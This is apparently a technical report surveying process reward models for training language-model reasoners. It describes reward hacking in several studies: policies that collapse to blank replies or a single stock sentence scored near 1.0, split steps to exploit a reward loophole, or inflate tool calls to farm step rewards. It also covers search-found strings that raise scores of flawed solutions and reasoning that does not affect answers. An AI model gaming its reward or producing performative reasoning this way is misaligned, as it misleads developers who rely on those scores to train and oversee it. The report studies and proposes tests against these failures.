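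| Policy | Answer checks only | Supervised PRM only | Unsupervised PRM only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8* | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | Failed too early to test | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | Failed too early to test | 48.6* |

The starred results are favourable to the PRMs, because to get them a developer would have to notice the failure and go back to an earlier version of the policy.

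With the supervised PRM, the larger mathematics model collapsed in fewer than 50 updates and the smaller one after several hundred. The general Qwen2.5-7B model collapsed at about update 30. Its solutions suddenly became very short, its distance from the starting policy jumped, and it began to answer with only a blank line. The PRM gave these replies a reward of about 0.65. Later in one run, the policy instead began to continue the instructions in the prompt, writing sentences about how to format an answer or define variables.

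With the unsupervised PRM, both mathematics models finished training without signs of hacking. The general model showed none until about update 100, then failed in a milder way by writing one correct opening step and stopping. For example, when asked for the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$, it wrote only that $2n-7$ must be 3 or −3. The PRM scored that response at 0.99. This is reasonable as a correctness score, because the step contains no error, but the problem was using it as the reward for a finished solution.

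To test whether the labels or the training method made the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues then trained a third PRM in the ordinary supervised way on step labels produced by the unsupervised PRM. With this PRM, the policy learned to put an entire solution into one long step instead of collapsing to empty replies. In the example they publish, that step solves the problem correctly and checks the answer, so the policy avoided having its steps scored separately without necessarily losing the ability to solve problems.

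They infer that the pattern in the labels mainly determines how a policy will exploit a PRM. The experiment supports this for the empty replies, which stopped when the human labels were replaced. But the second and third PRMs led to different behaviour, one short step and one long one, even though the third had learned from the second's labels, so the training method probably matters too. The test covered only one policy.

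Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems did not prevent hacking with the supervised PRM, and in the smallest model hacking began earlier. Cheng and colleagues, however, found that the same mixture helped. The two teams' PRMs had different base models, so the proportion of problems that need answer checks to prevent hacking may depend on the PRM.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that PRMs should be judged by how they affect a policy's learning. The unsupervised PRM was only modestly good at detecting errors, yet its training runs were relatively stable, which supports that view.

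### Tying each step to the outcome

A PRM that scores an opening step at 0.99 has judged the step without asking whether a solution will follow. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, address this by making the step rewards add up to an estimate of final success. Their Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) predicts $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the solution is still on course after $t$ steps is

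$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - h_k)$$

and the reward for each step is the change in the logarithm of that chance:

$$r_t = \log S_t - \log S_{t-1} = \log(1 - h_t)$$

If the three steps of a solution have $h$ values of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.05, the rewards are about −0.05, −0.69 and −0.05. They add up to −0.80, which is the logarithm of 0.45, the predicted chance of a correct answer. No reward can be above zero, so adding a filler step cannot raise the total.

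Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained the model on the *Math-Shepherd* data with three objectives: a high final $S$ for correct solutions, a low final $S$ for incorrect ones, and a high probability of error at the step labeled as the first mistake. The third objective raised best-of-128 accuracy on MATH-500 from 38.2% to 47.6% when applied to a tenth of the data, and to 56.6% when applied to all of it.

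CRM's reward is derived from potential-based shaping, in which progress rewards cancel out when summed. In CRM, what remains after they cancel is the PRM's own estimate of success, not the true outcome. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only when the true reward is also present, so CRM without answer checks could still fail if a policy learned to write endings that the PRM scores too highly.

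The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on six benchmarks. The last column excludes two of these, both AIME contests, because each has only 30 problems and the model answered each problem only once.

| Reward | Average of six | Average without AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9 | 49.5 |
| PURE | 42.2 | 53.4 |
| CRM | 48.5 | 56.2 |
| Answer checks | 43.7 | 53.8 |
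| PRIME, with answer checks | 44.5 | 56.0 |
| PURE, with answer checks | 46.7 | 58.4 |
| CRM, with answer checks | 49.7 | 59.5 |

CRM has the highest average with and without answer checks, but much of its lead comes from AIME 2024. It solved 13 problems there without answer checks and 10 with them, and the drop is probably due to chance. The last column is a fairer measure of its advantage over PURE, which is about 3 points without answer checks and 1 point with them.

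The team tracked reward, length, accuracy and a repetition score. To compute the score, they measured the share of two-word sequences in a response that repeat earlier ones, did the same for three-word sequences, and took the larger share. With an ordinary PRM, the reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell and the repetition score approached its maximum. In one example, the policy set up a problem about an arithmetic sequence, then repeatedly wrote the heading for the sum of the first nine terms, and ended in fragments of words. With CRM, repetition stayed low and accuracy kept improving.

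The form of the reward mattered as much as the PRM used to compute it. When the team used $1 - h_t$ instead of its logarithm, the average over the six benchmarks was only 36.8%, and solutions became very short. The short solutions are puzzling, because $1 - h_t$ is always positive and adding it up should favour longer ones. Taking the logarithm of an ordinary PRM's scores did not work either.

Under CRM, the policy also used more self-checking expressions, such as "wait" and "let's verify", per thousand tokens as its accuracy rose. The team also counted "however" and "alternatively", which often have nothing to do with checking. The count therefore measures writing style and does not show whether the policy found or corrected any errors.

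The same team found that the PRM design behind PRIME was the weakest of those they tried in beam search. With 100 samples and their smallest reward model, it reached 47.5% on MATH-500, compared with 58.1% for an ORM and 63.0% for CRM. The PRM was fixed in those tests, so PRIME's good training results probably come more from constantly updating the PRM than from the accuracy of its scores at any one time.

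### Rewarding only up to the first error

Another remedy is to use the PRM only to find the first error. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Save the Good Prefix* that PRM scores are too biased to maximize, but that good PRMs can locate the first wrong step fairly well. Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), gives a correct solution the usual reward of 1. In a wrong solution, the PRM locates the first error, and the text before it gets a smaller reward $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5.

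Suppose one of four solutions is right, and the first third of each wrong one is valid. Every token in the right solution starts with a value of 1. In the wrong solutions, tokens before the error start with 0.5 and the rest with 0. The method then subtracts the group's average, which is $(1 + 3 \times 0.5/3)/4 = 0.375$. The last two columns show the same calculation for plain answer rewards.

| Text | VPPO, one of four right | VPPO, none right | Answer reward, one of four right | Answer reward, none right |
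|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.625 | – | 0.75 | – |
| Wrong solution, before the error | 0.125 | 0.333 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong solution, from the error onward | −0.375 | −0.167 | −0.25 | 0 |

Unlike answer rewards, VPPO does not penalize the valid steps at the start of a wrong solution, and it still provides a training signal when every attempt fails. For a tree of $H$ steps in which correct paths are rare, a problem far simpler than real reasoning, the team proves that the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to $H$ with VPPO, but at least as fast as $2^H/H$ with answer rewards. For 20 steps, $2^H/H$ is about 52,000.

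Of 3,000 wrong solutions from a training run, 88% had at least one valid step before the first error, and the valid part averaged 34% of the steps. To test whether these openings were worth keeping, the team took AIME 2025 problems that a model had failed in all 32 attempts and sampled 32 continuations from each valid opening. At least one continuation succeeded on 8 of the contest's 30 problems. This is encouraging, but the comparison is uneven because 32 failed attempts can supply 32 openings, which give the model more than a thousand further tries.

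The PRM was the filtered 7-billion-parameter model that did well on ProcessBench, and any step scoring below 0.8 counted as wrong. The team compared VPPO with two simpler ways of using a PRM. One mixes the average step score into the final reward, and the other rewards a wrong solution according to the share of its steps before the first error. The figures are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

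| Policy | GRPO | Average step score added | Share of steps before the error | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO outperformed GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points. It also raised the chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in 128 attempts by 2.5 to 6.6 points, which suggests that the method preserved a wider range of approaches. Adding the average score made every policy worse than GRPO.

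The first version of VPPO had a loophole. The policy had to number its steps, and the program started a new step at each number. If a long step contained an error near its end, the policy could split it so that most of the pieces came before the error and earned the reward. During training, the number of steps grew substantially and the solutions became wordy. Liu, Yu and colleagues closed most of the loophole by withholding the reward from the last part of the valid text, a stretch as long as the question, where the pieces of a faulty step usually fall. They admit that this length has no deeper justification and that the method still depends on how the policy marks its steps.

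VPPO reinforces the opening steps that the PRM accepts, so it rewards validity more directly than PRIME or progress rewards do. But it does not check for errors in solutions that reach the right answer. Trace error can therefore persist under VPPO, and the reported results would not reveal it because they measure only final-answer accuracy.

### Making the step reward conditional or temporary

Posterior-GRPO, another variant of GRPO, deals with the same weakness from the other side. It pays for reasoning quality only when the result is correct. In its simplest form, a reward of this kind is

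$$R\,(1 + w q)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the quality score and $w$ is its weight. With $w = 0.5$, a right solution with a quality score of 0.9 earns 1.45 and one with a score of 0.4 earns 1.2. A blank reply or a lone opening step earns nothing, however highly the evaluator rates it.

This rule can distinguish sound from unsound reasoning among solutions with right answers, whereas VPPO treats all such solutions alike. It does not help on problems that the policy always fails, where VPPO is most useful. It also does not fully prevent reward hacking, because a policy that already gets the right answer can still raise $q$ by writing in whatever style the evaluator scores highly.

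A developer can also use the step reward early in training and then remove it. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this on an agent that edits film trailers with software tools. Depending on the task, the agent, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, chose shots, ordered them, trimmed them, or added sound and transitions to a rough cut. The last task, Fine Cut, was the longest, averaging 87 turns before training.

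Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn, and a different Gemini model or a fixed program scored the result. The credit for turn $t$ was

$$A_t = A^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda A_t^{\text{process}}$$

where $A_t^{\text{process}}$ compares the turn's score with the same turn in other attempts at the task. One run kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another lowered it to zero between updates 20 and 30. The team then ran each trained agent four times on 81 tasks from films it had not seen.

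| | Outcome reward only | Fixed step reward | Faded step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all tasks | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on Fine Cut | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts cut off before completion | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns with a self-correction phrase | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |

With a fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more images and called more tools as training went on, but it often used up its allowance before delivering an edit. Each inspection could earn a good score by itself, so the step reward encouraged the agent to keep inspecting. This resembles the policy that planned without solving, although here every action may have been sensible when the judge scored it.

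When the step reward was faded, the agent kept doing much of the extra inspection, and task completion recovered. On the three shorter types of task, the average was 0.568, against 0.559 for outcome reward alone, a difference too small to mean much. Nearly all of the benefit came from Fine Cut. On that task, the judge had rated 36% of the untrained agent's turns as harmful and 17% as helpful, so a single attempt often mixed good and bad turns. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent learns little from one reward for the whole attempt when turns are mixed in this way, which would explain why turn scores helped most on Fine Cut.

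Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the reward after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. A developer with a new task would have to do a similar trial run, or watch the process and outcome curves and lower the weight when they diverge. The agent trained with the faded reward also wrote the longest reasoning and the most self-corrections, but the researchers counted only phrases that introduce a correction and did not check whether the corrections were valid.

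## Experiments that separate valid reasoning from its presentation

A policy that learns to write longer solutions with more phrases about checking its work may be reasoning better, or it may only have changed its style. To distinguish between these, researchers change either the wording or the reasoning of a solution, keep the other fixed, and measure how much the reward model's score changes.

### Two changes to one solution

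Suppose Jeff works 3 miles from home and walks there and back five times a week. The table gives a short solution for his weekly distance and two altered versions of it.

| Version | Text | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The trip is 3 miles each way, so he walks 3 + 3 = 6 miles a day and 5 × 6 = 30 miles a week. | Yes |
| New wording | One round trip covers 3 + 3 = 6 miles. Five of them come to 5 × 6 = 30 miles. | Yes |
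| New reasoning | The trip is 3 miles each way, so he walks 3 + 3 = 9 miles a day and 5 × 9 = 45 miles a week. | No |

The first two should score almost the same and the third far lower, as with the three versions of the remainder step. Both tests are necessary because an evaluator that gave every solution 0.8 would pass the wording test but fail the other.

Changing the question, for example by moving Jeff's workplace to 8 miles away, can also make the solution wrong while keeping its presentation the same. But an evaluator can catch this kind of error by matching numbers, without following the argument.

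### Rewording and corrupting ordinary solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of change to solutions from ProcessBench. The resulting dataset, PRM-BiasBench, contains thousands of pairs of original and altered solutions, covering eight types of change. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions and checked that each differed from its original only as intended.

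The team scored the pairs with two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. One was a Skywork model, whose last step score estimates the chance of success. The other was Zhang and colleagues' filtered Qwen model, whose lowest step score shows whether a solution contains an error. The table gives the average change in score.

| Change | Should the score fall? | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
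| Longer wording | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| New order within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question | Unclear | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording changed the average score by only 0.01 to 0.04, while the effect of corrupted logic varied widely between models. Skywork's scores changed little when false assumptions were added, which may be partly justified. In the published example, the added assumption is that two numbers are both greater than 20. A solution can include that assumption and still reach the right answer, so a score that predicts success need not fall much.

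Tiwari and colleagues contradict themselves on which PRM better detects an unrelated question. In their text, they write that Skywork reliably penalizes the mismatch, with the distribution of score changes peaking at a fall of about 0.8, and that the Qwen PRM largely misses it. In their summary table, the Qwen PRM reacts more strongly. The two accounts of Skywork cannot both be right, because with an average fall of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. The benchmark results are therefore not enough to tell which PRM is better at this.

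Two features of the design may make the PRMs look less sensitive to wording than they are. First, people inspected only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5 and could drop a pair if they found a problem with it, so a rewording with a large effect was more likely to be dropped than one with a small effect. Second, high scores have little room to rise. The Qwen PRM's scores fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers changed, so the original solutions in that test must have averaged at least 0.85, and a rewording can raise a score of 0.95 by only 0.05. A flawed solution with a low score would leave more room for the effect to appear.

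Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that these PRMs detect fluent text and do not verify reasoning is stronger than the table supports. GPT-4o's rewordings are all fluent, so a fluency detector and a reasoning verifier would both give them stable scores. Scores also fell by 0.85 when only the numbers in the question changed, which would be very unlikely if the PRMs detected only fluency.

### How much the question matters

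In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how the question affects a reward model's scores. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, removing the question changed the scores least, swapping in an unrelated question changed them more, and changing the question's numbers changed them most, particularly on GSM8K.

In PRM-BiasBench, too, changing the numbers lowered scores more than substituting an unrelated question did, even though the unrelated question makes the solution far more wrong. This is probably because PRM training data contain many solutions with a misread number and hardly any that answer a different question.

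The team also tested how these changes affect best-of-8, averaging the results over four mathematics benchmarks. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter PRM chose among them.

| What the PRM read | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of the solution | 29.7 |
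| Unrelated question and full solution | 23.2 |
| No selection (a single answer) | 24.8 |

Without the question, the PRM still added 6.3 of the 8.2 points it normally adds. Xu and colleagues infer that reward models measure a solution's internal consistency and not whether it follows from the problem. This fits the second row, but solutions often restate the question's numbers, so a PRM can get much of the missing information from the solution itself.

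Replacing the question with an unrelated one is weaker evidence for their view. Every candidate is wrong for the new question, so a perfect evaluator would reject them all and choose among them at random. Its accuracy would then be about that of a single answer. The PRM's accuracy was roughly the same, so it evidently uses the question when there is one.

### Length, padding and order

PRM-BiasBench found that longer wording slightly lowers scores, but Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found that it consistently raises them. They lengthened steps by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them verbosely. They then built a correction that estimates the effect of length and subtracts it.

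When a Qwen PRM chose among 16 solutions, a version of this correction raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 45.0% to 49.0% and cut the length of the chosen solutions by 44%. Any length penalty would favor shorter solutions, so the reduction in length proves little. The gain in accuracy suggests that length had been biasing the PRM's scores, though accuracy rose by only half a point on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems.

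Differences between the PRMs may explain part of the conflict, and the rule for combining step scores may explain more, because the same PRM can look robust to padding under one rule and vulnerable under another. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) padded solutions with steps that only restated earlier ones. With the Qwen PRM, 47.6% of solutions gained more than 10% in score, and the correlation between score and correctness fell from 0.43 to 0.35. Their analysis assumes that the overall score is the average of the step scores, which rises whenever the added steps score above that average. Tiwari and colleagues instead used the lowest step score as the overall score for the Qwen PRM. Under that rule, padding can't raise the overall score unless it also raises the scores of later steps.

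Shihab and colleagues also added confident words such as "clearly", which lowered the correlation with correctness by at most 0.02 for any of their five PRMs. Reordering the steps lowered it more, from 0.38 to 0.23 for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, even though the procedure was meant to keep every step after the ones it depends on. Some of that drop may be justified, because invalid solutions may have remained in the data. Annotators judged 11% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid, which would be about 565 of the original 5,000, but the team removed only 313 solutions for all reasons combined.

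Layout can matter more than tone. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested general reward models, which rank whole answers. In the mathematics part of a standard benchmark, every right answer appeared in a box and every wrong one under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's ranking accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust, even to changes it had not seen in training. On reasoning questions, it lost 15.8 points under such changes, compared with 20.7 without this training.

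### Text optimized against the PRM

In all these tests, the researchers chose the changes without regard to their effect on the score. Search and training favour whatever wording scores best, so Tiwari and colleagues also tested PRMs under optimization.

One experiment used an automated search to find strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings that worked best on the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM raised its average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on flawed solutions that the search had not used. The 7-billion-parameter version's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.39 at best, and the Qwen PRM's scores hardly changed. Each set had only eight solutions, and the strings were not natural text. The experiment therefore shows that one small PRM can fail badly, but it does not establish that PRMs in general are this vulnerable.

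In the other experiment, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using PRM scores as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never rose above about 4%. To find out what the policy had learned, they reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics and scored them again.

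| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues call this 43% the style component and the remaining 57% the content component.

With the Qwen PRM, the policy collapsed within 100 updates. It answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stopped. The reward was 1.0 and the accuracy was zero. Other correctness PRMs have caused the same kind of collapse.

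### Whether the rest of the gain is better reasoning

The 43% is evidence that the policy had learned wording that the PRM overrates. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy stayed low. Skywork's score is supposed to estimate the chance of a right answer. If the policy solved at most 4% of the 2025 problems, as it did with the 2024 problems, an accurate score would average at most 0.04, but the reworded solutions averaged 0.472. In that case, better reasoning could justify at most about a tenth of the 0.395 gain.

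Rewording can also preserve many things besides good reasoning, including the number of steps, the density of formulas, the choice of an impressive method and a definite final answer. Some of the remaining gain may come from valid partial progress that didn't reach an answer, but people would have to mark the steps to establish that.

The policy was small and the problems were far too hard for it. On AIME's 30 problems, 4% is about one right answer. With so few right solutions to reward, even a good PRM would have struggled. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* derives the accuracy that best-of-N approaches with many samples when the evaluator accepts every right solution and a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones:

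$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the policy's solutions that are right. The formula also gives the share of accepted solutions that are right. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that share is 91% when $p$ is 0.5 but 29% when $p$ is 0.04. A policy rewarded for solutions that such an evaluator accepts would learn mostly from wrong solutions on AIME problems. In other experiments, though, stronger policies trained only on PRM scores became more accurate, at least for a while.

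The rewording test also lacks a control. The published comparison covers untrained solutions, trained solutions and reworded trained solutions, but not reworded untrained ones. Rewording might lower any solution's score, for example by disturbing its layout, or raise the score of clumsy text by tidying it. If $B$ and $T$ are the mean rewards before and after training, and $B'$ and $T'$ are the means for the same solutions after rewording, the share of the gain that depends on learned wording is

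$$\frac{(T - T') - (B - B')}{T - B}$$

The published figure of 43% assumes that $B' = B$. The table shows how the share would change under other assumptions.

| Effect of rewording on untrained solutions | Share of the gain due to learned wording |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 17% |
| −0.02 | 38% |
| 0 | 43% |
| +0.05 | 55% |

The closest available substitute for a control is the average change of −0.02 in PRM-BiasBench, which would put the share at 38%. That change comes from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM on much easier problems, so it may not apply here.

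If a control confirmed a large effect, it would mean that a PRM can be insensitive to wording in ordinary solutions but sensitive to it in solutions from a model trained to maximize its scores. Both can be true because the benchmark measures the average effect of rewording, whereas training tries many thousands of wordings and reinforces the ones that score well. Rephrasing changed Skywork's scores by an average of −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If rewordings of a single solution vary that much and their effects are roughly normal, the best of just 64 would gain about 0.10.

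### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

A step can be valid and plainly worded and still contribute nothing to the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that assigned its final answer a probability of 0.97 at the first step. It then wrote ten more steps, all arithmetically correct, but that probability barely changed. A reward for correctness would score all ten steps highly, while a reward for progress would score them near zero.

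Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that several families of reasoning models typically moved from tentative guesses to a stable answer well before the reasoning ended, often in a single step. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on a reasoning step is to delete the step and see whether the answer changes. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the visible reasoning of 16 models. On GSM8K, the answer changed 87.5% of the time for o4-mini and 8.8% for GPT-5.4. Reasoning can still be useful when this figure is low. For Kimi-K2.5 it was 1.4%, yet writing out the reasoning raised that model's accuracy by 94 percentage points. Later sentences often repeat earlier results,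 so the argument can survive the removal of any one sentence.

Tests that corrupt steps can also mislead when the solutions state their final answers. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) put errors into the last third of GSM8K solutions and had a 3-billion-parameter model answer after reading them. Accuracy fell by 76 points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when Garcia removed that line and kept the reasoning, so the test had mostly detected where the answer was written. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, accuracy at 7 billion parameters fell to almost zero, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

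Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing the text with changing the model's internal activations. Their 4-billion-parameter model looked up a chain of made-up facts and stated each intermediate result. Editing a stated result changed the final answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. Replacing only the activations at that step did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% at random positions. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the stated steps. Part of the gap between the two methods may come from the limits of activation replacement, though, because replacing the activations of the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time. The task is also much simpler than mathematics.

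Rewarding right answers does not reliably make a model depend on its reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at each point and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. During outcome-reward training of a 3-billion-parameter model, this dependence fell on 19 of 40 tasks. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Adding the measure to the reward increased dependence without reducing accuracy.

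Cutting text removes information, so a policy can earn that reward by holding back useful content until the end. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, avoid this by shuffling the steps and keeping their content. Their score is

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde s^{(j)})$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer after the original steps, and each $\tilde s^{(j)}$ is a shuffled version. If shuffling lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.9 to 0.6, $F$ is about 0.41. Only solutions with right answers receive the extra reward. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 46.8% on five kinds of puzzle it had not seen, compared with 41.8% for outcome rewards alone. When a planted hint changed its answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 34.0% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the best alternative.

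Order is only a partial test of dependence, because a proof can need three separate cases and still work with them in any order. This reward may therefore favour arguments that form a single chain.

### A procedure for testing a new PRM

A developer can combine the useful parts of these experiments into one procedure. The thresholds and sample sizes below are suggestions.

1. Decide what the score should estimate and how to combine the step scores, and keep both fixed throughout. For a success score, use errors that change the final answer.
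2. Choose problems that the policy solves between about 20% and 80% of the time, and collect about 400 sound solutions that people or a formal checker have verified.
3. Make a flawed copy of each solution by changing one number or inference. Have the same language model reword the sound and flawed copies in a more polished style, which gives four versions of each solution. Have people check a random sample of every type, without seeing the scores.
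4. Score all four versions. The averages might look like these invented ones:

| | Original wording | Polished wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Flawed | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Polishing raises the score of a sound solution by 0.03 and that of a flawed one by 0.25, so a test on sound solutions alone would miss most of the problem. It is also useful to record how often a polished flawed version outscores its sound original, because a search would then choose the flawed version. With 400 pairs, a rate near 10% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

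5. Apply selection pressure. Make 4, 16 and 64 rewordings of each flawed solution, keep the highest-scoring one, and see how quickly the rate from step 4 rises. If it climbs steeply, the PRM is risky for wide searches and for training, however stable its average scores are.
6. Train a policy briefly with the PRM as its only reward, and track accuracy on problems with known answers. Reword solutions from before and after training with the same model, and calculate the share of the gain due to learned wording with the control included.
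7. Have people mark the errors in solutions from before and after training, without telling them which are which. The part of the gain that survives rewording counts as better reasoning only if they find fewer errors.
8. If the PRM will be used to monitor how a model reaches its answers, test dependence as well. Garcia recommends three controls. Measure accuracy with the question alone, note where the solution states its answer, and corrupt every part of the solution in turn instead of only the end.

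## Training reports from laboratories, and step rewards outside mathematics

Laboratories that train large models sometimes report which rewards they used or abandoned. These reports usually cover larger models and longer training runs than academic experiments do. But they seldom compare two runs that differ only in the reward, so they are better evidence of what a developer did than of why it worked or failed.

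### What laboratories have stated

Outside descriptions of a model's training can be wrong even when the developer has published its own. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the laboratory's paper, reports that the team used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, either for steps or for outcomes. Yet *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the model as using a stepwise reward model trained on human-marked reasoning.

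OpenAI did not use PRM scores to train a policy in its 2023 experiments. It does not appear to have said publicly whether it used step rewards to train the reasoning models it has released since 2024, so claims that it did are inferences from the earlier research. Little seems to be public about the current practice of most other leading developers either.

DeepSeek described its rewards in detail. For R1-Zero, the first version of its R1 model, a program checked each final answer or ran the code against tests, and a second reward required the reasoning to appear between set markers. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A large model can therefore learn to reason well without step rewards, though the run doesn't show whether step rewards would have helped. The same kind of training didn't improve AIME results for DeepSeek's models of 7 and 16 billion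 parameters, which became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Most of the PRM training experiments described earlier used policies of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so their results may not carry over to larger models, and results from larger models may not carry over to smaller ones.

The final R1 model received some rewards that depended on its reasoning text. One was based on the share of words in the intended language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. The reward model for harmlessness scored the reasoning as well as the answer, while the one for helpfulness scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning. None of these rewards measured whether a step was valid. Some developers warn against rewarding the content of reasoning text because the text may then reveal less about the model's behaviour. This concern conflicts with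 the alignment argument for step feedback.

### Why DeepSeek set PRMs aside

DeepSeek lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts. It found them good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. Its one-paragraph explanation gives no figures and does not describe the PRM or the labels. The team cautions that its failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

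One of its objections is that fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Later experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues support this, because the policies they trained learned to merge or split steps for more reward. The PRIME training method avoids the problem by scoring every token.

DeepSeek also found it hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. This objection has weakened for mathematics, where an evaluator trained without step labels had done well on ProcessBench by 2026. However, the solutions in ProcessBench are short, while R1 can write tens of thousands of tokens.

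Labels are still a problem in other fields. *MedPRMBench* (2026) used a medical PRM to score solutions that three language models wrote for 5,456 examination questions, with 64 solutions per question. Weighting the majority vote by these scores helped only slightly, and the benefit varied with the model that wrote the solutions.

DeepSeek's strongest claim is that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the PRM to prevent this complicates the whole process. Many later runs did collapse through reward hacking, but "inevitably" is too strong as a general statement because others did not. PRIME kept its PRM up to date using only answer checks, and two policies trained with an unsupervised PRM finished without signs of hacking. However, those runs lasted fewer than 600 updates, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, so they do not show that training with a PRM would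 avoid reward hacking at DeepSeek's scale.

Whether step rewards are worth using probably depends on how often models reach right answers through bad reasoning. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark paper unrelated to the training method of the same name, compared a reward for right answers with one that also required a consistent derivation. The second reward raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 37.1% to 41.7%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 43.2% to 47.1%. The judge was a 120-billion-parameter model, much larger than either trained model, which illustrates DeepSeek's point about computation.

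### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the checker

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a system that depends on a learned reward. It goes beyond checking final answers because a correct answer can follow from flawed reasoning and because many proofs have no final answer.

Their verifier reads a whole proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor gaps, or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. It gives one score per proof, so it is not a PRM in this report's terms, but unlike an ordinary ORM, it has to examine the steps to reach that score.

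To train the verifier, mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs. The verifier's reward was

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

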